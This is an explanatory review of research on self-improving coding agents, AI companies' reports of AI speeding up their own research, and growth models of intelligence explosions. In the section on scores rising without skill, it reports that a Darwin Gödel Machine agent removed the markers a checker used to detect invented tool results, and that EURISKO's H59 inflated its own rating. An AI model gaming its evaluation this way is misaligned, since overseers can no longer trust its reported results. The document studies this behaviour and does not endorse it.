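|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always develops the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always develops the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

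The archive helped, since the version that kept only its newest working agent made almost no progress. But the last two versions each cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full system, so the comparison does not control for spending.

Some of the improvements carried over to other benchmarks and models. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. When run with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well. With either Claude model, it scored only about one percentage point higher on Polyglot than the starting agent.

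### Judging an agent by its descendants

A search for better agents needs parents with high metaproductivity, the capacity to produce good successors, which may differ from skill at the test tasks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measure it over an agent's clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search and $U(a')$ is the success rate of agent $a'$, the agent's clade metaproductivity is

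$$CMP(a) = E\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big].$$

This form assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the system estimates it from the tests that the clade has taken so far:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{n_s^C(a)}{n_s^C(a) + n_f^C(a)},$$

where $n_s^C$ and $n_f^C$ count the clade's successes and failures. Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tests and its descendants 30 of 80, while agent B has passed 9 of 20 and its descendants 51 of 80. A has the better score of its own, at 60% against 45%, but B's clade has passed 60% of its tests and A's only 42%. The search will usually develop B.

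It chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. For each agent, the system draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1+n_s^C),\ \tau(1+n_f^C)\big)$$

and develops the agent with the highest draw. With $\tau = 1$, B's draws have an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. A clade with few tests has more scattered draws, so it still gets chances. The system sets $\tau$ to the total budget divided by the remaining budget. When a tenth of the budget is left, the standard deviation of B's draws falls to about 0.015, and the search concentrates on the clades that look best.

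The Huxley-Gödel Machine also schedules testing and editing separately. It tests an agent on one task at a time, so an agent that fails its first few tasks doesn't use up a whole round of testing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to every agent's true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their version of a Gödel machine keeps either the parent or the child after each edit and can't return to the one it discards. Every agent it can still reach descends from the one it keeps, so that agent's clade metaproductivity equals the machine's expected result.

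The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests don't affect one another, that each edit uses one unit of the budget, and that proofs use none. The last assumption assumes away a major obstacle to building a Gödel machine. The theorem also doesn't cover the estimate, which averages over a clade instead of predicting its best member.

Wang and colleagues therefore compared the estimate for each agent in a finished search with the best score that any of its descendants reached. They excluded the agent's own tests and the branch containing that best descendant from the estimate, so that it would not include the result it was meant to predict. They ran the same comparison using the agent's own score in two other systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always develops its best agent so far. They gave more weight to agents with more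 tests when calculating the correlations.

| System and estimate | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade's results | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score was a poor predictor of how well its descendants performed. The clade estimate's advantage is less certain on SWE-bench, where the estimate's figure falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for the alternatives, if every agent counts equally. The estimate also can't help with a new agent, which has no descendants yet.

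With 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40% to 56.7% in 517 CPU-hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also with 800 tests, reached 53.3%, or two fewer tasks, in 1,231 CPU-hours. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 27.1% in 2,385. The saving in time is much clearer than the gain in quality, though some of the saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with these two systems and a third.

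A larger run with 8,000 tests started with a stronger agent and raised the score across all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. The score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used.

### Better evidence and cheaper tests

The systems so far base most edits on one failed attempt at one task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, added two kinds of comparison. The agent may compare its own attempts at two tasks to find a recurring fault. Or it may compare its attempt with that of an agent from another lineage on the same task, and adapt whatever the other agent did better. Both use logs that the search has already produced, so they require no extra tests.

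Liu and colleagues compared their Mendel Gödel Machine with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving both the same model and starting agent, 200 tests and 24 edits. On Polyglot, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 73.3%. The two systems took about the same time.

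The version without comparisons across tasks scored 79.7% on Polyglot, and the version without comparisons across lineages scored 74.6%. The second version scored lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which reached 77.9%, even though it still had a source of evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacks, so a difference of a few points may be chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat the searches.

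Testing is the largest expense in most of these systems. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reduced this expense by having a language model compare each new agent's code with the code of up to ten strong agents. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. The system fully tests the agents that look most promising first. The company in Matheson's bidding example faced a similar choice between a few cheap samples and an expensive prototype.

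After 30 edits, which cost $150, the best agent scored 35.1% on Polyglot with o3-mini. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7% after 80 edits. But the two systems used different models to write their edits, so the higher scores may not be due entirely to the judge.

### Searching without task scores

Two systems use no task scores during the search. In one, *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), the agent learns from records of its earlier attempts to edit itself. For example, if it had trouble reading a long file during one edit, it may build a better file viewer in the next. Two lineages of the agent run in parallel for ten generations, and each can read the other's records.

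Success rates, averaged over the two final agents, rose in all six combinations of model family and benchmark. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where one agent using a GPT-5.6 model improved from 43.8% to 55.1%. The agent from the other lineage reached only 44.9%. Individual results also varied in other combinations, and one of the 12 was below the starting score.

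The search cost $6.52 with GPT models and $4.03 with DeepSeek models. Two searches guided by test scores cost $7.53 to $12.35 and $7.90 to $8.59, and found agents of broadly similar quality. These searches used only ten test tasks each, so the saving would be larger compared with a search that tested its agents more thoroughly.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe a system called ELITE. In each generation, it makes seven separate edits to copies of the same parent agent, reads the resulting code and combines the changes that seem compatible. The new agent must pass basic checks, such as whether it runs and can call its tools, but it never attempts a benchmark task.

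Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley systems, using the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for all three. The two older systems guided their searches with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The scores are averages of three runs.

| | Starting agent | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, used by Darwin and Huxley | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
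| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Tests during search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Estimated cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other systems on their own search tasks and beat them on the other two benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. Without its basic checks, ELITE averaged 52.0% across the three benchmarks, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

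These results do not mean that testing is useless, because a single edit to this starting agent was often enough for a large gain. In one run that Ren and colleagues analysed, six of the first seven edited copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on the Pro tasks, up from 60%, while the seventh scored 3.3%. Testing adds little when most changes help and the bad ones are easy to spot. It should be more useful once the obvious improvements have been made, because the agent can no longer assume that a sensible-looking change will help.

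### Whether the improver itself improves

A search that keeps trying edits and saving the good ones can produce better and better agents without any recursive improvement. One way to check whether later agents are also better at editing is to rerun the search with the starting agent making every edit.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this change lowered the final SWE-bench score from 50.0% to 39.0% and the share of new agents that worked at all from 51.3% to 32.5%. In SelfSearch, it lowered the average score on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks by 1.7 points with GPT models and 2.9 with DeepSeek models, or about two to four tasks. Both results suggest that the improver was better without this change, but the SelfSearch difference is small and comes from one search per model family.

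In SelfSearch, one GPT lineage built a tool in the sixth generation for reading records of earlier edits, and the other lineage adopted it in the next generation. Using the tool showed that several short excerpts could still add up to an overlong response, and both lineages then added limits on output. The final agents never used the tool on benchmark tasks, so its whole value lay in making later edits easier, which is the term $B$ in the investment comparison.

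Coding agents have an advantage in improving themselves, because fixing other people's code and editing one's own require much the same skills. An agent that gets better at judging research papers doesn't thereby get better at programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting two parts in one editable program. One part does the task, and the other, the improver, edits both.

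The experiments tested the system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a given paper, and on writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians from five runs of each version, on test tasks the agents never saw during the search.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
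| Improver fixed | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions with a fixed improver or no archive, but its lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. Its gains on paper decisions also look larger than they were. The starting agent scored 0 because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the early progress came from fixing that.

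The most direct test of the improver was grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, a task that the search had not used. Zhang and colleagues froze an improver, let it produce up to 50 new agents, and measured the gain in test score from the first agent to the best new one. The median gain was 0 for the starting improver and 0.63 for improvers from the earlier searches.

The earlier searches had also changed the part that does the task, so Zhang and colleagues transferred the two parts separately. The improver alone produced a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the task part alone, although the task part's results varied widely between runs. This is good evidence that the searches had produced a better improver, and that it was also useful beyond the original tasks.

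The improvers had acquired, among other things, a memory and a way to track scores across generations. In one memory entry, an agent recorded that its last change had made it accept 94% of papers, and planned stricter criteria for the next version. Some of the gain in mathematics grading again came from fixing the answer format, which had caused the first agent to score 0 there.

The advantage did not clearly last in a longer experiment, where the improver could keep changing itself for 200 rounds. Searches that began with a transferred agent reached a median score of 0.64, compared with 0.61 for those that began from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. A better improver gave the search a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that it raised the final score or that progress accelerated.

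Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement. They kept the tasks, language models and evaluation method fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parent agents.

### Whether edits fix the failures that prompted them

Most of these systems show the agent a failure and ask for an improvement. If the score rises, the agent may be diagnosing its failures well, or the search may be trying many haphazard changes and keeping the useful ones. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) uses the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to distinguish between these explanations.

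The Darwin system often picks the failure that an agent learns from at random from all the tasks its parent failed. If the agent learns something specific from that failure, its edit should fix that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the chosen task 12 times, when about 16 would be expected if the choice made no difference. The success rate was 8.3% on the chosen tasks and 11.6% on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of 10 percentage points for the chosen tasks.

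The edits may still have been useful. The Darwin system asks for general improvements, and three different failures early in one run all led to a proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines. But in the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six, and scores rose by an average of only 1.1 points. Edits by better agents did not raise scores by more. Apart from the larger share of new agents that worked, the logs contain little evidence of recursive improvement.

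Rong He then simulated the search with edits that were as likely to hurt as to help, using the spread of effects and the noise measured in the real runs. The median best score in the simulated searches was 51%, close to the 50% that the real system reached. Selection among undirected changes could therefore explain the whole rise, although the simulation can't exclude other explanations. The improvements in the simulation are real, unlike the lucky scores of useless changes in the earlier example with 20 candidates, but the search finds them without any prediction of which edits will help.

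In a controlled experiment, Rong He had small language models revise their own instructions after seeing either the failure they were meant to fix or another failure of the same kind. Seeing the target failure raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B fixed it by 20 percentage points. For Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant. Fixing the target failure did not reliably improve results on new questions.

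### When the score rises without the skill

Some agents have raised their scores by exploiting the evaluation. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents were supposed to stop inventing the results of tools they had not run. One agent removed the markers that the checker used to detect invented results. EURISKO's heuristic H59 also inflated its own rating.

An agent can't memorise the answers to hidden tests, and a large gap between its scores on visible and hidden tasks is a warning sign. The agent can still exploit the visible score during the search, though hidden tests make it more likely that people will notice afterwards. In the main Darwin experiments, the model that proposed improvements could read the official tests for failed tasks, but Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions.

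A score can also mislead without any trick, when the search adapts the agent to the tasks it uses. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the Darwin and Huxley systems gained more than 26 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing on the other benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tested the seven edited copies and kept the highest scorer. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the best result of any version, but only 62.0% on Polyglot, two points below the starting agent. That version was run only once, so the drop on Polyglot may be chance, but the gap between the two benchmarks is much larger.

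### Controls that are still missing

Few of these experiments give each method the same amount of computation. Liu and colleagues matched the number of tests and edits, but many comparisons match only the number of rounds. A stricter control would also give the starting agent as much money as the search cost and let it spend that on more attempts at each task, since making several attempts was one of the improvements the Darwin system found. That system's better agents also tended to use more computation per task than the starting agent, so some of their gains depended on using extra computation each time they ran.

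Held-out tasks are more common than repeated searches, but researchers often use them to test only one or two final agents from a single search. Running several complete searches and scoring the resulting agents on the same held-out tasks would show how much of a gain comes from the method and how much from luck.

Most of the searches are also short. The Mendel Gödel Machine made 24 edits, and SelfSearch and ELITE ran for ten generations. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first accepted update raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four added only 5 points. This looks like diminishing returns, though the score also had less room to rise. To test for recursive improvement, researchers could save the improver after 10, 50 and 200 rounds, then give each saved version the same starting agent and the same budget. If later versions produced larger gains, the improver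 would be getting better.

The experiments also don't test whether an agent can tell which edits are worth making, because people decide in advance how many edits to allow and the agents don't have to forecast what an edit will gain. In some cases, the payoff can be calculated afterwards. One SelfSearch agent spent 1.9 cents less per task than the starting agent on SWE-bench Multilingual, so the $4.03 search would pay for itself after about 213 such tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same agent saved only 0.3 cents per task, so it would take about 1,340 tasks.

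An agent deciding whether to start that search would need to estimate the saving and the number of future tasks. The memory notes in Hyperagents hint at this kind of estimate. After the change that made it accept 94% of papers, the agent set a target of 62–64% accuracy for its next version. If agents recorded such a forecast and an estimated cost before every edit, researchers could compare them with the results on hidden tasks and see whether the agents' estimates became more accurate as their code improved.

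## What AI companies report about AI improving AI

The agents in those experiments edited their own scaffolds while the model's weights stayed fixed, but AI companies also change the weights. At Anthropic, staff use the current Claude model to write code and run experiments, and the results help them train the next one. People still set most of the goals and budgets, so the system that improves includes the company as well as its models.

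Company reports are harder to interpret than experiments on self-editing agents. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point with one thing changed, but a company can't repeat the year without AI to see what difference it made.

Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. A company with people in charge throughout can still improve recursively in the broader sense that each gain makes further gains easier.

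### A gain measured in training time

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is a small example of AI improving AI, with a benefit that was easy to measure. A Gemini model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. People choose the program and write the test. Google DeepMind used the system on a kernel (a short program for one of the basic calculations in training) that multiplies large matrices. The new kernel was 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

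The two percentages are consistent if the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. Even a 1% cut can be valuable. It saves 240,000 processor-hours in a training run that uses 10,000 processors for 100 days. If the search for the kernel took less computation than that, the first such run would save more than the search used, and every similar run would save the same amount again. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the training of their successors, but only by 1%.

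### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which came out in June 2026, compares the company's recent work with earlier periods.

| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024 level) | 8 |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months before) | 76% |
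| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× |
| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's, at selected moments | 51% (November 2025) | 64% |

The first row counts lines that went into production code. Anthropic considers the figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's code and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

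Some of the extra work would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on the problem, so the benefit to Anthropic was having fewer errors, minus the cost of making and checking the fixes, rather than four years of saved wages.

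Experiments can measure time savings more reliably than polls. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared how long software developers took with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later study, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but the margin of error for each group included no effect. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, perhaps by much more than it measured, because the mix of developers and tasks in the study may have hidden some of the speedup. These results are too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do.

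The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test in which Claude rewrites a small training program to run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so real training has not become 52 times as fast. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up across models is more informative, because every model starts from the same code.

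Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as when it trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, roughly ten times what two people would work in a week, and their computation cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

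The last row of the table shows how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The 64% in the table covers only the detours, so it does not mean that Claude usually makes better choices than researchers. To benefit from its advice, a researcher would have to recognise when a detour was likely.

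In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its model research, a figure that depends on how the company decides who led a project. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is a target, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research today.

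### METR's estimate of the speed-up

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. The METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

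The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

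METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

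METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

The size of a speed-up depends on what it is measured against. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be moving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would then be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2).

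Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls in October 2026, when they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain can differ from the company's. Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast, and the other half is waiting for training runs. The whole project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it is only 1.85 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude can write it.

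*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a list of the data METR saw, which includes how Anthropic's spending on AI agents changed over time. Outsiders need those figures to compare the speed-up with its cost. Research that moves twice as fast may still be a poor investment if the agents use processors that would have produced more progress in other experiments.

### Withheld evidence and commercial interests

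Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free use of companies' models. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted evidence.

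Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR is unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

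Anthropic has reasons to prefer a high figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public during the assessment, and rapid progress may attract investors. In *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, Tom's Hardware asked whether *When AI builds itself* was marketing. But a company may also prefer a low figure, because a high one could put it over a safety threshold it set for itself.

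The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report may have understated how much AI speeds up research. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

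METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Choosing experiments before seeing the results

A company that wants AI to direct research needs to know whether a model can tell which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, ranging from selecting training data to making a model resist hostile prompts.

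Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, proposed experiments and drew conclusions. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so a Researcher gained nothing by being a better programmer. Each run could use one H100, a processor for AI work, for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to act as Researcher under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

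If a model needs 20 hours of processor time to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

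This is close to judging the value of an improvement before spending resources on it. The Researcher has to choose an experiment without knowing the result, and a poor choice wastes processor time. But the multiplier also depends on having good ideas and interpreting results correctly, and the Researcher didn't have to decide whether the task deserved 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested foresight more directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. If a Researcher can already predict an experiment's result, it can use the processor time for a more uncertain one. Models have achieved errors about halfway between the error from assuming that the score won't change and the lowest error that random variation allows.

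Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated what extra thinking is worth by making Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient with processor time, though the margin of error included no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. At their price of $2.50 an hour, the full 40 hours of processor time cost only $100, so the extra thinking probably cost more than it saved. It could easily be worthwhile in a laboratory where each experiment uses thousands of processors.

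Real research also rarely has such a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from luck. Those experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component, but neither did any of the experts'.

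*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was more useful, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

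### Whether the gains compound

A company can double its speed of progress once without the gains compounding. Suppose it made one unit of progress a year until October 2025 and has made two a year since. Its speed may stay at two units, if better tools caused a one-time gain, or it may double again with each new model. After only one year at the higher speed, the company's records could look much the same in either case. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

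TasteVal's results also depend on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns could explain the difference, because a model can then reach the expert's final score much sooner and still finish only slightly ahead.

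To test for compounding, a company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same amount of computation, and repeat this with each generation. It would then have to measure how much sooner the faster teams' work made the next model available, and whether that model sped up research further.

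## Growth models and expert judgement on runaway self-improvement

An improvement to AI can speed up the next one, because better AI does better research, but the next one may also be harder to find. Economists have built growth models to work out which effect is stronger, and other researchers have asked experts what they expect.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's question

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

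One objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that new ideas may become harder to find, or research may run short of something other than intelligence. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original machine, the next is 5% better than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total improvement over the original never exceeds about 21%.

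Yudkowsky later restated the problem in economic terms. According to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), he defines an intelligence explosion as what happens if investing mental work in better thinking makes the returns on that work come faster. Researchers can at least try to measure those returns.

### The basic model

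Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed number of processors. Their software efficiency, $A$, is the amount of useful work they do per unit of computing power, so when it doubles, the same processors can run twice as many automated researchers. Let $I$ be all the research done so far, and let $r$ be the number of times efficiency doubles when $I$ doubles. Then

$$A \propto I^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} \propto A.$$

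To double efficiency, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take:

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
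|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With $r = 2$, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. With $r = 1$, progress continues at a steady rate. With $r = 0.5$, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

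### What the basic model leaves out

Infinite efficiency after 41 months is impossible, so something must stop the process earlier. $r$ already reflects how quickly ideas have become harder to find, but it can fall as the easy ones run out. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept that $r$ must eventually drop below 1 because of computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, though some parts of the software are already close to theirs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel running at 50% of its maximum efficiency, whose efficiency can double only once more.

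Experiments and training also take time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more. In the table's first row, the fifth doubling would take three months. If every doubling required a new three-month run, later doublings could not be any shorter, and progress would stop accelerating and settle at four doublings a year, a sixteenfold annual gain. Developers may avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run.

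The model also assumes that AI can do every research task and that the number of processors stays fixed. Tasks that only people can do would slow progress. More processors would speed it up, and companies can already buy them with the revenue from better AI.

### Estimates of the returns

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated $r$ for three fields of AI by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, their proxy for research effort. Davidson and Houlden made a similar estimate for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and Ege Erdil and colleagues made one for computer chess in 2024. These estimates appear below with a newer one from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

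| Estimate by | Field | Central value of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but all but one of the ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that counting papers misses work that spills over from other fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired a technique used in language models. Their model comes from the study of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it may not hold when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold.

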